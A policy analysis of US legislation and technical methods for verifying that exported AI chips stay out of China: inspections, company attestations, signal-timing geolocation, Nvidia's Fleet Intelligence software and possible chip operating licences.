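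Congress may do the latter through the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include three measures on chips, according to Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter. House and Senate leaders had already approved them. One is the AI Overwatch Act. For at least 18 months, it would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, including the B200 and B300, to China and other countries of concern. It also contains provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres. The other two are the Chip Security Act, on tracking exported chips, and the Match Act, on chipmaking equipment.

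The AI Overwatch Act would make part of current policy harder to reverse. BIS already presumes it will deny licences to export Blackwell chips to China, but it could change that policy with a new rule, as it did for the H200 in January 2026. The Act's ban would prevent BIS from doing so for 18 months. The ban, as Eastland describes it, would not cover the H200, because that chip belongs to an older generation. This makes little immediate difference, because Nvidia has said it has stopped selling the H200 to China under licence.

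By 4 December the final text of the defence bill was not public, and both chambers still had to pass it and the President sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years, so the chip measures have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in the bill. A similar attempt failed in 2025, when Nvidia and the White House persuaded Congress to remove the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for AI chips. Nvidia is in a weaker position after the Megaspeed affair, and President Trump has said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips.

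The bill's effect on data centres will depend on its wording on remote access. If the bill gives BIS authority over the computing service itself, BIS could require a licence from an operator that buys no new chips and keeps the same tenants, the case in which its current legal position is weakest. If the bill only restricts exports to data centres that serve Chinese companies, it would mostly repeat Section 744.24 and leave the argument about existing services unresolved.

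## Checking that chips stay where they were licensed: inspections, company statements and signal timing

The November 2026 rule relies mainly on suppliers asking questions before a sale. The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, would require every advanced data centre chip sent abroad to have some means of checking after the sale that nobody has diverted it to China or another embargoed country.

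### What the Act would require

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in the Senate, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among its sponsors in the House, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A House committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, as FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) records. Huizenga offered a revised text for the defence bill in June. The final version is probably similar, since Eastland reports only minimal changes to the chip measures.

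*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) gives the Commerce Secretary 210 days to report to Congress on which checks would work, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to put them into force. If the President signs the defence bill in late December 2026, the requirement would start by the end of 2027. It would apply to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of chips. Chips already in a foreign data centre would not need a check unless they moved or changed hands, although the Secretary could still verify where they were.

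The text lists three acceptable methods: inspections at the site, signed statements from a trusted company, and timing signals between the chip and a known server. The Secretary could also approve others. The methods could vary by region and company, so the checks could follow the country tiers. BIS might accept a company's statement in Germany but insist on signal timing in Malaysia. The Secretary's report may also recommend looser export controls for countries where chips have such checks. Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues for this kind of bargain and cites the AI Diffusion Rule's conditions for national operators as a precedent.

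The bill would let a reluctant Secretary do little. The version that the House committee approved in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires it only as far as the Secretary's own recommendations support it. The Secretary could also waive the requirements for reasons including an undue burden on American competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

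### Inspections and the odds of finding a breach

BIS has about a dozen export control officers abroad, in places such as Singapore, Dubai, New Delhi and Taipei. It completed roughly 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal year 2023, with help from embassy staff and agents visiting from the United States. Those checks covered every kind of controlled item, including machine tools and aircraft parts. Congress gave BIS about $191 million for fiscal year 2025 and $235 million for 2026, but this money also pays for licensing and investigations at home.

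How much a limited number of visits can achieve depends on how common diversion is. If a share *f* of sites has diverted chips, a randomly chosen site is honest with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that all *n* visits go to honest sites is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of reaching at least one site with a breach is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 2% of sites in breach and 30 visits, this is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

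| Share of sites with diverted chips | 10 visits | 30 visits | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | Over 99% |

If 2% of sites were in breach, BIS would need 149 visits for a 95% chance of inspecting at least one of them. That is about a tenth of the checks it made in 2023, so it is feasible if AI chips have priority. But finding one breach would leave most of the diversion in place. If 20 of 1,000 sites had diverted chips, 30 visits in a year would find 0.6 of them on average. A smuggler with one site would face only a 3% chance of a visit that year, which may not deter much when a single shipment is worth tens of millions of dollars.

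The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise a breach when they see one. If they miss half of the breaches they see, the 45% chance falls to 26%. This seems a realistic worry, because conspirators in the Super Micro case staged non-working servers for inspectors. Inspectors can apply the same formula to the servers within a site. If 5% of a site's 1,000 servers are dummies, switching on 30 randomly chosen servers and checking their identities would expose at least one dummy about 79% of the time, whereas counting the racks would expose none.

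Using evidence to choose sites helps more than adding visits. If tips or shipping records point to a group of sites where 20% have diverted chips, ten visits there have an 89% chance of including at least one site that has diverted chips, compared with 18% for ten random visits at the 2% rate.

The June text provides for "periodic" audits but does not specify who must carry them out. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice. He is right, because a dishonest operator that knows the date can prepare. The Secretary could require such inspections by regulation, without a change to the Act. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, discusses using accredited private auditors to spread the work. These auditors would need protection from pressure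 by the data centres that pay them. Government and private inspectors both also need the host government's consent, which China withheld from American officials until 1998.

An auditor could avoid travel by inspecting a data centre over a video call, directing a technician around the hall and asking to see particular serial numbers. IAPS considers this less demanding than a visit but easier to stage or fake, including with AI-generated video, and recommends keeping physical inspections for high-risk exports.

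### Company statements

A company can also sign a periodic statement that all its chips are accounted for. Under Huizenga's text, the signer must be a company headquartered in the United States, a subsidiary of one, or another organisation the Secretary judges reliable. An American company must also certify, in a way the Secretary can verify, that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips and operates, repairs and disposes of them. The text is unclear on whether a foreign signer judged reliable must meet the same conditions.

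Microsoft could probably sign a statement confirming the location of the chips in the data centres it runs in Abu Dhabi. It could not sign one for chips that G42 operates, despite its stake in the company. G42 could sign only if it became a US company or if the Secretary found it reliable. Otherwise, its chips' location would need to be checked by inspections or signal timing. Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, would have faced the same choice.

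An auditor can check such a statement against records. Nvidia's sales records show which serial numbers the company bought. Repair records show which chips went back to a manufacturer, and disposal records should account for the rest. If a company claims to hold 10,000 chips but its records cover only 9,400, it has to explain the other 600. The records are less useful if the same employee maintains all of them, so an auditor would still want to see and test some of the machines.

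A false statement would break the Export Control Reform Act. Anyone who wilfully breaks it faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, and BIS can impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction. These penalties are a much greater threat to a company with American managers and assets than to a Malaysian shell company, which is a good reason to restrict who can sign.

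The signed statement would also help prosecutors. As in Singapore's fraud cases, they could prove that a company lied about its chips without having to trace every server to China. But a statement that chips are "accounted for" need not say who rents them, so Microsoft could truthfully sign one for a hall in which a Chinese company rented every chip.

### How a signed reply bounds the distance

Signal timing relies on the fact that no message can travel faster than light. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key the manufacturer put in it and returns the result. The server checks the signature against the chip's public certificate and measures how long the exchange took. The number is new each time, so the chip cannot prepare its reply in advance.

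Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. The signal has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server, though it may be much closer. A stricter calculation would use 300 km per millisecond, because radio signals travel faster through air than light does through fibre. That would put the chip within 1,500 km.

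Export control often requires only a rough location. The island of Hainan, the nearest large part of China to Singapore, is about 2,000 km away, so a chip there would need at least 20 milliseconds to respond to a server in Singapore over fibre. A chip in Johor, just across the border from Singapore, should respond in two or three milliseconds. From a response that fast, BIS could conclude that the chip was not in China without knowing which building it was in.

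Location is harder to verify in countries closer to China. Hanoi is only about 150 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to reply to a server in the city within 1.5 milliseconds to show that it wasn't in China. Fukuoka, in southern Japan, is nearly 900 km from Shanghai, so a server in Fukuoka could easily be used to distinguish a chip there from one in Shanghai. A server in Tokyo might not be enough, because if the reply from Fukuoka took an indirect route and needed 19 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 1,900 km of Tokyo, including Shanghai. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study of the method, uses Japan and China as its case study.

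Timing replies to several servers narrows the area where a chip could be. If a chip answers a server in Singapore in 10 milliseconds and one in Bangkok in 14, it must be within 1,000 km of Singapore and 1,400 km of Bangkok. Those two circles overlap mostly on the Malay Peninsula and in the sea around it. Extra servers also help when one breaks down or has a poor connection. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) summarises an IEEE Spectrum account of such a system, with reference servers around the world.

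Every extra millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server. Delays arise because internet cables rarely run in a straight line, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip takes time to compute its signature. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since congestion only slows messages. It cannot safely subtract time that the operator blames on slow equipment, because a chip farther away could cause the same delay.

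A slow reply is therefore weak evidence of smuggling, because a chip in Johor with a bad connection and a chip in Shenzhen might both take 40 milliseconds to respond. The test can confirm that a chip is close to a server, but it can never show directly that the chip is far away.

The key matters because the server measures the distance to whatever device holds the key. If someone copied it to another computer near the server, that computer could answer while the chip was in China. Tee and Happel note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access to a chip could extract its key. They propose instead to identify each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, and report up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. It is not yet known whether this works for hundreds of thousands of chips as they age and change temperature.

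### Tests and costs

Transformer describes a demonstration of signal timing on an H100, which shows that the method can work on a chip already in wide use. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill of that name, claims an accuracy of about 50 miles (80 km). Guaranteeing that a chip is within that distance of a landmark server requires a total round trip of at most 0.8 milliseconds. That accuracy is plausible for a chip in the same city as the server, but not for most chips in a large region with few servers.

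Signal timing would require only an update to a chip's firmware, its built-in software, and not a new chip design, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* IAPS estimated that setting up a system would cost less than $1 million. That is a small fraction of BIS's budget, though someone would still have to keep the software secure and investigate chips that failed the test.

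The most thorough comparison is *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Feldgoise, covers its main findings. The researchers assessed physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite, network connections or signal timing. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some had other faults.

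A company statement based only on inventory software would therefore not meet CSET's standard, although the Act could allow a trusted American operator to rely on one. The researchers recommend that BIS let companies choose any method that meets the four criteria.

They also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Physical inspections never detected more than signal timing. This makes sense because a server can test a chip every day for almost nothing, while each visit takes up an inspector's time. If one visit cost $10,000, visiting 1,000 sites once a year would cost $10 million, more than ten times IAPS's figure for setting up a timing system.

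However, this result comes from a simulation, and nobody has tested signal timing against smugglers trying to defeat it across a large number of chips. Feldgoise says the method has serious limitations and recommends supplementing it with physical inspections, especially to follow up a suspicious result. Timing can narrow the search to a few suspicious sites, and inspectors can then check whether the chips are missing.

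Feldgoise expects the checks to raise smugglers' costs but says nobody can know how much smuggling they would prevent. The Foundation for American Innovation's paper *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software is easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that it would be a cheap deterrent, particularly for large data centres. This seems right, because although hiding ten chips from a check may be practical, a smuggler with 10,000 would have to keep up the deception for every one of them.

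### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has already built much of what signal timing requires. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described the software as an optional update, first for Blackwell chips, that would estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with servers run by Nvidia. The company was also looking at ways to support older chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* cites a Reuters report that the software would be about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation, which can usually identify a country.

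The product, Fleet Intelligence, also helps data centres manage their equipment. It records each chip's power use, temperature, condition, configuration and network delay, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, which summarises an article in The Register. The chip signs the data with a built-in certificate before it goes to Nvidia, so an operator could not report a missing chip as present just by listing its serial number.

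On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, as Megaspeed does. The software will let these customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 data centre chips and that the company will continue its own visits to customers after delivery.

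Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Such estimates are very uncertain because some smuggling goes undetected, but 100,000 is small by comparison.

The new requirement should increase coverage, though perhaps not among the buyers who matter most, because a trading company that claims to be buying servers for a factory is not a neocloud, nor is a middleman that never intends to run the chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose. Nvidia could refuse further sales, but that would do little to deter a smuggler who uses each company only once.

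A smuggler could also leave the software off. The main warning sign would then be a chip that doesn't respond, but this can happen for many innocent reasons. Chips spend time in transit or storage, where, as IAPS notes, signal timing cannot locate them. They also break down, and some owners keep them off the internet for security. Suppose BIS monitored a million chips, of which 2,000 had been smuggled to China and stopped responding, while another 10,000 were unresponsive for ordinary reasons. Only one in six unresponsive chips would have been smuggled.

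Patterns would help to separate them. If ten chips in a hall of 5,000 stop responding, they probably need repair, but 500 that all stop a week after delivery would justify an inspection. Huizenga's text would let BIS require companies to report failed checks and signs of tampering, after a reasonable time to repair the fault. Nvidia did not say in its announcement that BIS would receive such warnings automatically. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* also describes the software as serving Commerce Department audits, so BIS may first have to decide whom to audit. CNAS (2025) recommended in June 2025 that companies notify BIS of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership of controlled chips, which would fill part of this gap by giving BIS a list to compare with the location data.

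### Objections from industry and security specialists

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But Foster, a physicist who once designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that when he privately discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, they responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

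Fleet Intelligence is better evidence than Foster's recollection, because Nvidia can hardly regard the idea as infeasible if it requires its customers to use location software. The association still has a point when it calls the idea "untested", because estimating the location of cooperative customers' chips is much easier than catching uncooperative customers. Its other members may also be less prepared than Nvidia.

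Nvidia has also questioned the need for these checks. In October it told MIT Technology Review that the known diversion was "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing power China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026, in Spanish). But the checks are meant to find diversion that nobody knows about yet.

Security specialists worry about adding any remote function to valuable chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the Act with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. Clipper had a built-in way for the government to read messages, and in 1994 a researcher found a serious flaw in it. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) also argues that the Act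 would give hackers something new to attack, and that attaching it to the defence bill has prevented a proper debate.

The comparison with Clipper goes too far, because Clipper gave officials access to the content of messages, while a landmark server needs only a signature and a time. But any software that answers outside messages can have flaws, and a flaw in Nvidia's could affect data centres all over the world. The risk depends on how much the software can do, so a program that only signs random numbers is safer than one that can also change a chip's settings.

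The Center for AI Safety Action Fund overstates the text when it replies that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. Under Huizenga's version, nothing in the Act may be construed to direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip from working outside an approved area) or anything that meaningfully undermines security. But the Act does not expressly prohibit these things, and it preserves the Secretary's powers under other laws.

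Privacy depends on what the software collects. Location checks need little more than a chip's identity and its reply time. Fleet Intelligence also gathers power and temperature readings, which Nvidia could use to work out how busy a customer's data centre is, and some of those customers compete with companies in which Nvidia invests. Some countries also restrict what data companies can send abroad, so under the June text the Secretary has to allow for their laws.

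Foreign buyers may distrust the chips whatever the software does. TRT World reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which Nvidia denies having. A government in the Gulf or Southeast Asia might reasonably ask what else an American company could do through the same connection. Independent experts could reduce that concern by examining the code. Landmark servers run by several organisations would also help, because neither buyers nor BIS would have to rely on Nvidia alone.

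### Why location does not reveal the user

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. None of the three methods in the Act could show which.

Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, describe remote access through the cloud as the easiest option for Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented chips abroad supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power. If that is roughly right, even a perfect location check would leave a large source of computing power untouched. Better checks on smuggling would also make renting more attractive, unless the November 2026 rule worked too.

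Huizenga's text only partly addresses the problem. It requires the Secretary to study ways to detect whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the checks it then requires cover only diversion to a country of concern. The Secretary could also keep a record of each chip's location and "current end-user". That term does not usually include tenants, so a record for Megaspeed's chips might have listed Megaspeed but not Alibaba.

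Usage records would fill more of the gap. For each customer, a cloud provider could record the company's name and ultimate parent, the type and number of chips assigned to it, and when each assignment began and ended. BIS could use these records to work out whether a data centre had exceeded the November rule's threshold at any moment, without seeing any customer's data or models.

Signed data from the chips could help check those records. If a provider reported that 1,000 chips stood idle in March but their power readings showed them running at full speed, BIS would have a reason to ask who was using them. The readings would not identify the users, and the provider's records could still omit a tenant's hidden owner or Chinese client. Usage records, like the logs of the supercomputers that the United States sold to India and Israel, are most useful when someone other than the operator can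 verify them.

### Licences that a chip must check

A location check can show that a chip is in the wrong country, but it cannot stop the chip from working. According to Infobae, Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and require each chip to verify its licence before connecting. He had a similar plan by 2025, when Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that he wanted to keep improperly licensed chips from starting up.

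In one possible design, the licence would be a small signed file that named the chip and gave an expiry date. The chip would check the signature at startup, and would stop or slow down if the licence had expired. The owner would renew the licence every few months by showing that the chip was still in an approved place. BIS could also make renewal depend on the owner's usage records, so a data centre that concealed a large Chinese tenant would lose the use of its chips.

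This would give the United States a way to disable chips already abroad. With 90-day licences, diverted chips would stop working within three months unless someone had defeated the check. A shorter period would stop them sooner but would leave honest operators more exposed to failures in the renewal system.

Mistakes would do much more harm than in a location check, because a chip that wrongly lost its licence could interrupt a bank or a hospital, while one that wrongly fails a timing test only has to be investigated. Anyone who stole the key that signs licences might be able to keep smuggled chips running, and an attacker who controlled the renewal system could shut down data centres in many countries at once. Foreign governments would also have to accept that the US government could switch off computers on their territory, which could make Chinese chips more attractive even if they were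 slower.

Operating licences would do little about chips already abroad unless their owners installed new software, which smugglers would have no reason to do. The licences would also need a shutdown function, and supporters of the Chip Security Act have been assuring the industry that the Act does not require one.
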